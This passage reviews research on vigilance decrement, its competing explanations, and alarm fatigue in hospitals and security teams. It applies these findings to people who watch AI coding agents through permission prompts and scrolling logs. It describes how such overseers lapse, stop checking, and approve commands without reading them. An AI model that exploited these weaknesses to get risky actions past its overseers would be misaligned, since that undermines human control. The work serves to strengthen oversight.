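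Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies suggested the same pattern, though detection did not always decline in fast successive tasks. Swets set the boundary for a fast task at 24 items a minute. Permission prompts that arrive every two minutes are far below that rate, while a fast agent's log, which can add several lines a second, is far above it.

See and colleagues tested this account in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss, so sensitivity seemed to decline much more widely than Parasuraman had thought. Because the effect is measured relative to variation in the scores, it cannot be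 converted directly into missed signals.

They also separated sensory tasks from cognitive ones, and counted any task with letters, digits or other symbols as cognitive. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the average effect for each combination, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets (the numbers add up to 136, not 138):

| Kind of task | Slow stream | Fast stream |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
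| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |

See and colleagues found that the effect of event rate depended on both the type of comparison and the type of task (a three-way interaction). From the slowest rates to the fastest, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, the predicted loss became slightly smaller as the stream sped up.

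Judging an agent's commands is mostly a successive cognitive task. This is one of the combinations in which a faster stream did not increase the loss of sensitivity over time, but the evidence comes from eight conditions, three slow and five fast. Some tasks classed as "cognitive" also had little to do with meaning. In one, people watched a series of blurred digits for a zero, which was presumably difficult because of the blur. The meta-analysis therefore gives little guidance on whether a faster agent log would make its reader's sensitivity decline more steeply. A reader would still miss things in a log that is too fast to read, but this would happen from the first minute.

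### Whether sensitivity falls at all

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the evidence for a loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks was an artefact of rare false alarms. On their account, when people become less willing to report a signal (a higher criterion), hits fall but false alarms are already too rare to fall much further, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity.

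Suppose an overseer reviews 100 harmless commands in each half of a watch, with a true d′ of 3 throughout. The criterion rises from 1.0 in the first half to 1.5 in the second, so hits fall from 69% to 50%. The expected number of false alarms is below one in both halves, and the overseer may well make none. Since z(0) is infinite, a researcher has to replace the zero with a small number, such as half a false alarm in 100. The calculated d′ then falls from about 3.1 to 2.6, although the overseer can still tell harmful commands from harmless ones as well as before.

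Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some were lures, the names of animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers included all the words in the calculation, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not change.

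Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this experiment was not a suitable way to measure changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature. For instance, the floor effect does not easily explain Parasuraman's results, because the participants rated their confidence in every sound, so the calculation used much more data than a few false alarms. But Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects and lapses can both produce a false decline, and they recommend repeating the work of Parasuraman and See with methods that avoid them. Until someone does, the average effect of 0.71 is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

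Researchers can separate the possible causes with a newer method, in which they vary the strength of the signal from item to item and plot how often people report a signal at each strength. This psychometric curve is usually S-shaped. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. If people lapse, they sometimes miss even the strongest signals, so the top of the curve drops below 100%. Guessing "yes" during a lapse raises the bottom of the curve above zero.

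Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model of this kind, which in simplified notation is

P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((E − C)/N) + L × G

E is the evidence in the item, C is the point beyond which the person reports a signal, and N is the amount of random error in the person's judgement. L is the lapse rate, the probability that the person is not attending to the item. G is the guess rate, the probability that a person who has lapsed reports a signal. A loss of sensitivity appears as a higher N.

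The first results with psychometric curves were mixed. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, then applied the method to data from 553 people who had done a different task. An ordinary analysis of that task had shown a highly significant decline in sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate report that psychometric curves gave evidence for lapses instead. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decrement to lapses and a stricter criterion.

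The strongest evidence so far comes from *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 356 people watched pairs of small marks appear in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, and reported when the gap between the marks was larger than a set value. The researchers chose the speed and the noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People also had to compare each gap with a remembered value, much as in the successive tasks where Parasuraman found such a loss. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Over time, people adopted a stricter criterion for answering "yes", lapsed more often, and guessed "yes" less often when they lapsed. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to an error in how the model was specified.

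Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Their participants judged every image in a stream as short or long, so the researchers could distinguish a failure to respond from a judgement that no signal was present. Failures to respond became more common, but they did not account for the rise in the criterion, and d′ did not change significantly.

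Some recent evidence still suggests that sensitivity itself declines. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received no feedback during an 18-minute task showed a large fall in d′, slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. But d′ was calculated from hits and false alarms, so lapses alone could have lowered it.

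On balance, the decrement now usually seems to come from a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses. A true loss of sensitivity seems uncommon, at least in short watches. An overseer forty minutes into a watch can therefore probably still recognise a dangerous command when looking at it properly. But lapses cause overseers to miss even the obvious dangers they are there to stop.

### From laboratory streams to agent output

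These experiments differ greatly from a programmer reading what an agent has done, partly because the watches are often short. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007), in *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*, found that performance declined significantly during a 12-minute task, but blood flow and oxygen levels in the brain did not change over time as they do in long watches. Shalev regards it as an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon. If they are not, the recent evidence against a loss of sensitivity may not apply to an afternoon of oversight.

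The experiment by Gyles and colleagues is closer to an overseer's work in content, though not in length. They asked people to imagine being cybersecurity officers watching four servers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared. The numbers tended to be below 500 for normal activity and above 500 for malicious activity, but the ranges overlapped enough that people had to estimate the average of all four. One set in five was malicious. The researchers analysed 180 people's performance over 12 minutes.

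The hit rate fell by only one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, and false alarms fell by slightly less. In the model, however, the lapse rate (L) rose from 5% to 7%, and the probability of guessing "malicious" during a lapse (G) fell from 70% to 56%. People's estimates of the average also became more accurate, possibly through practice, and this offset some of the effect of the lapses. On these averages, the chance of missing an unmistakable signal, L × (1 − G), about doubled from 1.5% to 3.1% but remained small.

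The criterion did not change, although it does in most sensory tasks. Gyles and colleagues suggest that people could keep a fixed cutoff because the instructions gave them an easily remembered one, 500. A programmer told to "watch for anything risky" has no such number, so their criterion may well drift. A definite rule, such as objecting to any command that touches the production database, might be easier to keep to.

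Other cognitive tasks have produced much larger declines. In a 2019 study by Claypoole and colleagues, people did arithmetic on pairs of digits, and their hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Gyles and colleagues suspect that the rarity of signals matters, since signals made up at most 2% of the items in that study and 20% in their own. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a robust decline among 56 people in a visual task with target rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. But dangerous commands are likely to be rarer than any of these, so the small decline in the server task may underestimate the decline in real monitoring.

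Researchers had a similar difficulty applying vigilance findings to driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals, frequent irrelevant items and a prolonged task. They checked 69 vigilance tasks from driving research against the list. Tasks that were part of driving shared 36% of the features on average. For another 46%, the publications didn't include enough information to tell whether the feature was present, so the true overlap could be higher.

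Overseeing agents shares some of these features. Signals are rare, the work is prolonged, and output arrives at irregular intervals. According to the National Academies, irregular timing makes detection worse because people cannot rest between items when they don't know when the next one will come.

How long an item stays visible may matter more. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971, from the research up to that time, that detection did not decline when signals remained on display. A permission prompt stays until someone answers it, while a line in a scrolling log may disappear in seconds, so detection is more likely to decline over time for a programmer who watches the log. In most vigilance tasks, doing nothing also counts as reporting that all is well. At a permission prompt, it leaves the agent waiting, so a lapse causes harm only if the programmer presses "approve" without reading. When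 an agent acts unless someone stops it, the overseer is in the same position as Mackworth's participants.

The National Academies describe experiments from the 1960s in which people monitored complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their detection declined little or not at all, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout. An overseer whose detection rate stays steady all afternoon may therefore have been missing signals from the beginning.

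The same may be true of code review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, participants failed to recognise the fault in 41 of 71 tasks, although the tasks were short and the code stayed on the screen. A decline of the size that Mackworth measured would have made them miss the fault in only a few more tasks.

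## Why attention declines during monitoring

Psychologists have proposed at least five causes for the lapses and stricter criterion that develop during a watch. The remedy depends on the cause. Overseers need less to do if monitoring uses up a mental resource, but they may need more to do if it bores them.

### Depletion of a limited resource

According to the depletion account, attention draws on a limited supply, and lapses occur because close watching uses this supply faster than the person can replace it. A more demanding task should therefore make attention decline more steeply, especially if it also loads working memory.

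Hemmerich and colleagues list several experiments that found a steeper decline in harder tasks. The results for memory load are less consistent. In one study, extra load steepened the decline only when it involved the same sense as the monitoring. In another, it had no effect on the decline even when the sense was the same.

*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the account. Thirty adults saw pairs of lines for 150 milliseconds each and had to respond to about one pair in ten. In one version they compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both lines with a length they had to remember. The researchers chose line lengths that made the two versions equally hard to see (a d′ of 2.0). They expected more false alarms in the memory version but found fewer. Overall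 accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, with no significant difference between the versions, so there was little decline for memory load to worsen. The researchers' simulations suggested that holding a length in mind prepares people for the next pair, which might offset the extra load of remembering it.

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that performance drops too soon, and recovers too quickly after a brief break, to be explained by a slowly draining supply of attention. Hemmerich and colleagues add that rewards during a watch improve performance, though only for a short time. If the supply of attention had run out, a reward should not restore it.

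One version of the theory explains this with glycogen, a reserve form of glucose stored in the brain's support cells. The brain might draw on this reserve only when the task seems worth it, which would produce a short recovery followed by another decline. Nobody has yet shown that glycogen causes changes in vigilance.

### Underload and mind wandering

According to underload theories, by contrast, monitoring demands too little. Monotony bores people, who then respond automatically or start thinking about something else. If this is right, people's minds should wander more as their performance falls, and a more demanding task should help.

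Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tested the first of these predictions with 310 students. For ten minutes, the students watched digits appear on a screen and pressed a key for every digit except 3, which made up about 5% of the digits. The task resembles a run of permission prompts, where the overseer presses "approve" almost every time and only rarely has to hold back. Fifteen times during the task, the students rated how far their attention had strayed, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

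Between the first and last thirds of the task, accuracy fell by about 7% and the average mind-wandering rating rose from 1.4 to 1.8. Students whose minds wandered increasingly also tended to become less accurate, with a correlation of −0.48. That correlation is doubtful because the model used to estimate it produced a negative variance for the changes in accuracy, which is impossible. A second model, without this problem, gave a correlation of 0.38 between growing mind wandering and increasingly uneven response times. Mind wandering would then account for about 14% of the variation between students in how uneven their response times became. Even at the end, most students said they were nearly on task, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

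The second prediction has mixed support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which people did worse on an easy task than when they did two tasks at once. But *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance tasks* compared the digit task with an easier one, in which people pressed a key as soon as a target appeared. Their minds wandered more during the easier task, but their performance declined in both. People who monitor a demanding stream of information may therefore get worse at it over time even if their minds wander less.

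### Weakening control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who also questioned the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, proposed a compromise in 2015. In their resource-control account, a person's mental resources stay constant throughout the watch. The mind wanders by default, so keeping resources on the task requires executive control, the ability to direct thought towards a goal. As that control weakens, more of the resources go to daydreaming.

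If this account is right, control, measured separately, should decline alongside vigilance. Juan Lupiáñez's research group has a task that measures both in the same session. On most trials, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it, which requires control. On a fifth of trials, the central arrow is clearly out of line and people have to report that instead, which measures vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues, including Lupiáñez, report that the two declines were only weakly correlated. Another study found no decline in control.

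Researchers disagree about why control might weaken. Sharpe and Tyndall describe it as becoming fatigued, which reintroduces a form of depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues say that people adopt less effortful strategies because signals are rare. Control should recover with rest under the first explanation and with more frequent signals under the second. An experiment that varied both rest and signal frequency could distinguish them.

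### Opportunity cost and motivation

The opportunity-cost account may explain why people reduce their effort. A person can do only a few things at once, so staying with one task means giving up others. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the mind keeps weighing the current task against the best alternative. As a task goes on, the person gains less from continuing and the alternatives become more attractive, so they have less reason to do the task well even though they still can. Boredom is the feeling that accompanies this change.

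Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Inattention over time-on-task*, tested the idea by letting students turn on an unrelated video whenever they liked during a 20-minute task. The students saw a letter every 2.5 seconds and pressed a key if it matched the one before. The researchers told some of them that they could leave about halfway through the hour-long session if they did well.

The first study reanalysed data from 157 students in a laboratory, and the second tested 284 online. In both, hits declined in all groups but more slowly among students with the incentive. In the laboratory, the median student with the incentive had the video on for 15 of the 468 letters, compared with about 212 for the median student without the incentive. The incentive's effect on the rate of decline was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation that other effects left unexplained. Students' own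 ratings of their motivation also fell during the second study, though more slowly in the incentive group.

These results fit the account only partly, because it predicts that people will turn to the video more as time passes. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the share of people watching rose from 18% to 37%, but the two newer studies found no significant rise among students without the incentive. The incentive also led students to keep the video off, so it may have worked by removing a distraction rather than by strengthening attention. Removing a distraction would still help an overseer who has a phone on the desk.

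The online study is also harder to interpret because the researchers excluded a third of the participants for very poor scores, including 38% of those without the incentive and 29% of those with it. If the excluded students scored poorly because they stopped trying, the published comparison probably understates the incentive's benefit.

Schwartzman and colleagues also asked students how motivated and interested they had been. Those who gave higher ratings showed a smaller rise in mind wandering and kept steadier response times, but their accuracy did not decline significantly less. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial for the journal series that published both studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite this study and the experiments by Drody and colleagues as evidence that motivation and interest slow the decline in performance, but only Drody and colleagues found this for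 accuracy. Schwartzman's students also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have judged their motivation by how well they thought they had done.

Higher stakes might have a stronger effect than leaving early. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time, and suggest that the seriousness of missing a cancer may explain why. The study did not vary the stakes, though, and mammograms differ from laboratory stimuli in many other ways.

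The opportunity-cost account also has a theoretical problem. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, consider a task in which people compare each letter with one they saw two or three letters earlier. The three-letter version feels more effortful, yet the best alternative, such as daydreaming, is worth the same in both. The account can explain the difference if the harder version also leaves less capacity for daydreaming during the task. But it then depends heavily on how researchers define an opportunity cost, and Otto and colleagues think the definition may be too loose. If researchers can choose the definition after seeing the results, the account is difficult to refute.

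### Falling arousal

Arousal is the body's general readiness to react, ranging from drowsiness to agitation. It depends partly on noradrenaline released by the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem. People usually perform best at a middle level of arousal. A quiet shift might lower arousal until the person reacts slowly or not at all, while a frantic one might raise it too far.

In a study that fits this pattern well, Hemmerich and colleagues reported that performance declined markedly in tasks with low and high mental load but not in one with intermediate load. A later study did not replicate the result. The theory is also hard to test with a single task, because a researcher can attribute almost any decline to too little or too much arousal. A proper test has to measure arousal or change it directly.

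Caffeine and exercise can both change arousal. In *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue*, participants had caffeine, exercise, or a placebo before a demanding 30-minute task. Mental fatigue rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, and neither caffeine nor exercise significantly reduced the rise in the main analysis. This is evidence against low arousal as the cause of the fatigue people feel after hard work. It is weaker evidence about quiet monitoring, where arousal has more room to fall. The main outcome was also how people felt rather than how many signals they missed.

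Arousal may explain some kinds of decline better than others. Lupiáñez's group distinguishes the ability to detect rare signals from the ability to keep reacting quickly when every signal needs the same response. Caffeine and exercise affect the two differently. An overseer who only presses a stop button when an alarm sounds may therefore depend more on arousal than one who must judge whether a command is dangerous.

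### What a day of mental work does to the brain

The experiments above mostly last less than an hour. *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters … economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of people who worked for six and a quarter hours. A letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people compared each letter with an earlier one, and in the other they sorted letters by a rule that depended on colour. Twenty-four people did hard versions, which required remembering three letters back or switching rules often, and sixteen did easy versions.

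The difference in fatigue between the two groups appeared in their choices about money, but not in their accuracy or reported tiredness. Both groups kept their accuracy above 80%, and over the day their accuracy fell slightly and their tiredness ratings rose by similar amounts in each group. Between blocks of work, people chose between €50 that came with a delay or effort and a smaller sum that came with little or none. Both groups began the day choosing the easier option about half the time. The hard-task group chose it more often as the day went on, while the easy-task group did not change. *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* also found that mentally fatigued people were more likely to give up a larger reward that required more effort.

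If the same shift affects oversight, a tired overseer might still be able to recognise a dangerous command but be less willing to open the file that would reveal the danger. A test that measures only detection would miss this, and so would asking overseers whether they felt tired.

Wiehler and colleagues proposed a chemical cause. They tracked glutamate, which nerve cells use to signal to each other, with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a brain scan that measures concentrations of certain substances. By the end of the day, the hard-task group had more glutamate than the easy-task group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in executive control, but not in the visual cortex. The researchers suggested that glutamate builds up outside cells during demanding work and may become toxic there. The brain would then limit the build-up by making further control feel more effortful.

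The measurements support this only indirectly. Glutamate concentration did not rise significantly in the hard-task group. The groups differed because it fell in the easy-task group, which the researchers had not expected. Glutamate and a related substance, glutamine, did move more freely in the hard-task group's prefrontal cortex as the day went on. The researchers took this as a sign of build-up outside the cells, where molecules move faster. People with a larger increase in this movement also shifted more towards easy options (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation between this shift and glutamate concentration was weaker and not significant.

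Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argued from the quantities that the explanation cannot be right. The difference between the groups was about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre averaged over the tissue. The space outside cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be

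1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 millimoles per litre

The normal level there is about 0.003 millimoles. A few hundredths of a millimole kill cells within minutes, so the proposed level is roughly a hundred times too high for healthy volunteers. Möller suggested that the scans may instead reflect changes in how cells produce energy, or that people in the easy-task group adapted to the work and needed less activity. The objection applies to the chemical explanation but not to the change in people's choices.

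Later work has not settled the cause. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* found no sign that glutamate built up outside cells during a 20-minute task with changing rules, though a longer or harder task might have given a different result. *Neural fatigue by passive induction* found that repeated exposure to a visual stimulus was enough to cause cognitive fatigue, which suggests that exerting cognitive control is not the only cause. A seminar abstract, *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (CNRS, 2026), again proposes toxic by-products as the origin but says there is still "no mature theory of cognitive fatigue".

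There is better evidence that the prefrontal cortex is involved in some way. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) used magnetic stimulation to temporarily disrupt part of this region before people decided whether to do mental work. Based on their model of these decisions, the disruption appeared to reduce the fatigue that built up with effort. Because the researchers intervened in the brain, this is stronger evidence of cause than a scan would be.

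This work concerns a slower process that may add to the decrement over a working day, and none of it explains why detection can decline within ten minutes. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* separates two kinds of fatigue in a similar way. People in the study repeatedly chose between working for a reward and resting, and their choices fitted a model in which one part of fatigue recovered with rest and another accumulated throughout the session. A break may therefore improve an overseer's attention without returning it to its level at the start of the shift.

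### The argument that perfect vigilance is impossible

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that no human, however well trained or motivated, can achieve perfect vigilance, which they define as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings. In their view, all of these theories point to this conclusion, and it matters more than the theories' details.

One explanation is that several limits combine to make attention decline during monitoring. Attention strengthens and weakens several times a second, so it is never continuous. Networks active during mind wandering also support memory and creative thought, so the brain cannot do without them. People must periodically remind themselves of their goal, which briefly takes attention away from the task. Sleep and the body clock impose further limits that willpower cannot remove.

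Sharpe and Tyndall also consider apparent exceptions, including elite soldiers, experienced meditators, people absorbed in an activity, and users of the stimulant modafinil, all of whom can sustain attention unusually well. They argue that lapses still appear in these groups when researchers look closely. In their own field of lifeguarding, they report that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes.

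The argument is convincing for perfect vigilance, but that standard is so high that even a fraction of a second's inattention violates it. Such a brief dip would rarely make someone miss a warning that stays on the screen for ten seconds. Rapid fluctuations are also present from the first minute, so they cannot by themselves explain why people miss more signals in the fortieth minute. Practical conclusions depend on evidence about particular jobs, and the mammogram study suggests that decline is not inevitable in all of them.

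Peter Hancock has argued instead that the decrement results largely from the way experimenters impose monotonous watches on people. If so, redesigning the job could remove much of it. Hemmerich and colleagues respond that detection also declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But those jobs also impose watches on people, so the examples show that the problem exists outside the laboratory without showing that the brain makes it unavoidable.

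### What each account implies for a remedy

Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decline in attention and that several causes probably interact. The evidence supports that view. Incentives slow the decline, which simple depletion does not predict. But they do not stop it, so a lack of motivation is probably not the only cause.

The theories agree most about breaks, and their main disagreement is over how demanding the work should be. A manager who accepts the depletion theory would give each overseer fewer agents to watch, while one who accepts the underload theory might add a second task. The table lists the remedies each theory implies, whether or not anyone has tested them.

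| Account | Rest | Variety | Incentives | Lower demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Helps, because the supply refills | Helps if the new task uses a different resource | Help briefly at most | Helps |
| Underload and mind wandering | Helps by interrupting the monotony | Helps | Help if they make the task more engaging | Makes the decline worse |
| Weakening control | Helps if control tires | Helps if it makes the task easier to stay with | Help if the person can still exert control | Could help or harm, because the task needs less control but leaves more room for daydreaming |
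| Opportunity cost | Helps if people can do what they have been putting off | Helps by making the task more worthwhile | Help while they outweigh the alternatives | Has little effect unless it makes the task more worthwhile |
| Falling arousal | Helps if the break is active, or if a sleepy person can sleep | Helps by providing stimulation | Help if they make the person more alert | Harms a drowsy overseer and helps an agitated one |

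## How false alarms and reliable automation change what people check

An overseer who investigates 25 alarms and finds one real problem learns that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. An overseer who checks 25 pieces of an AI agent's work and finds one fault learns the same thing. People tend to check less when checking rarely finds a problem. The result is called alarm fatigue when they are responding to alarms and automation complacency when they are checking a machine's work.

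### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100,000 items pass through a detector and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous items and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. It then gives 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of items that are dangerous (the base rate), H is the detector's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate. Security researchers often use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which here is 96%, although F is only 2%.

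False alarms dominate because there are 999 harmless items for every dangerous one. Catching more of the dangerous items hardly helps:

| Detector | Dangerous items caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Catches everything | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Half as many false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold | 52 | 52 | 50% |

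The last row assumes the two overlapping bell curves of signal detection theory and a fixed detector sensitivity (d′ = 3.3). The detector's maker could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were real, but the detector would then miss 48 dangerous items instead of 10. Makers have little reason to do this. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) notes that vendors of security tools compete on their ability to detect threats.

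Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the low base rate of real attacks is still a primary cause of alert fatigue. With the detector described above, a new overseer has about a 41% chance of investigating 20 alarms in a row and finding nothing.

People adjust quickly to how often an alarm system is right, but not very efficiently. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People responded to about that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. When a system is right 75% of the time, someone who responds to every alarm makes the correct choice 75% of the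 time, while someone who responds to a random three quarters of them is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When people could not verify the alarms, they tended to respond to all of them or to none.

### Slower responses in hospitals

Hospital monitors produce false alarms on a similar scale. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days, a total of 2.56 million. Most were silent messages, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A patient can trigger a false alarm for an abnormal heart rhythm by brushing their teeth. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

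Even a correct alarm may need no action. Of the 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms instead of true ones.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether such alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms for patients' conditions in intensive care were actionable, and 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. Their statistical model gave these response times:

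| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw response times on the ward show a less consistent pattern. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the least exposed group. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the least exposed group. Nurses may have responded promptly to some alarms and dismissed others, though this group contained only 58 alarms. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours is probably busier than one whose patient sets off ten, and would answer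 more slowly even without having learned to ignore alarms.

Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses on a medical unit for 551 hours. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235, and that the median response time was 10.4 minutes. The nurses still reached patients with a lethal arrhythmia alarm in about a minute, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. They also responded faster if they had previously answered an alarm that needed intervention, as one would expect if people learn from experience whether checking is useful. But a patient who has already needed help is also more likely to need it again, so the faster response could be good judgement about that patient.

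In the same study, learning is hard to separate from workload and tiredness. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports response times of 3.5 minutes for nurses with one patient and 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than one. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would triple them over eight hours if the growth compounds. Nurses late in a shift are more tired but have also heard more useless alarms, and either could slow their responses.

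Not responding to an alarm can be reasonable. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study by Amanda Schondelmeyer and colleagues in which nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary. The danger is that the habit carries over to alarms that matter. Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely publicised in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

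Instruction seems to reduce the habit of discounting alarms only a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how intensive care nurses handled alarms before and after the introduction of an alarm management manual. The share of alarms that nurses silenced, ignored, deactivated without investigation or answered late fell from 61% to 53%. The manual did not change how often alarms mattered, so the nurses still had the same reason to discount them.

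### Security analysts and harmless triggers

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At one second per alert, even the lower figure would take one person nearly seven hours. From 2020, a router handled some alerts automatically, so people did not have to look at all of them.

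About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate reason. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period, so an overseer who relied on them could miss an attack even after checking every alert.

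Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 security practitioners, one of whom said 99% of alarms were false positives. Most of these were benign triggers, or alarms set off by legitimate activity. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, so each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts could not turn the rule off, presumably because it might also catch a real attack.

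With enough such experience, an analyst may recognise a familiar kind of false alarm without working out its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 working analysts six cases built from real alarms in their own organisation. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan or an unstable wireless connection, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have been right about two thirds of the time. An analyst who guesses from past alarms can therefore seem competent until an unusual alarm arrives.

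The controlled experiment on intrusion alarms tested more directly whether frequent false alarms make people worse at judging them. Its analysis covered 51 people, mostly recruited through a university, who reviewed 50 simulated alarms about users logging in from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The median participant in each group escalated roughly 85% of the real attacks, with no significant difference between the groups. However, median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 33% in the other.

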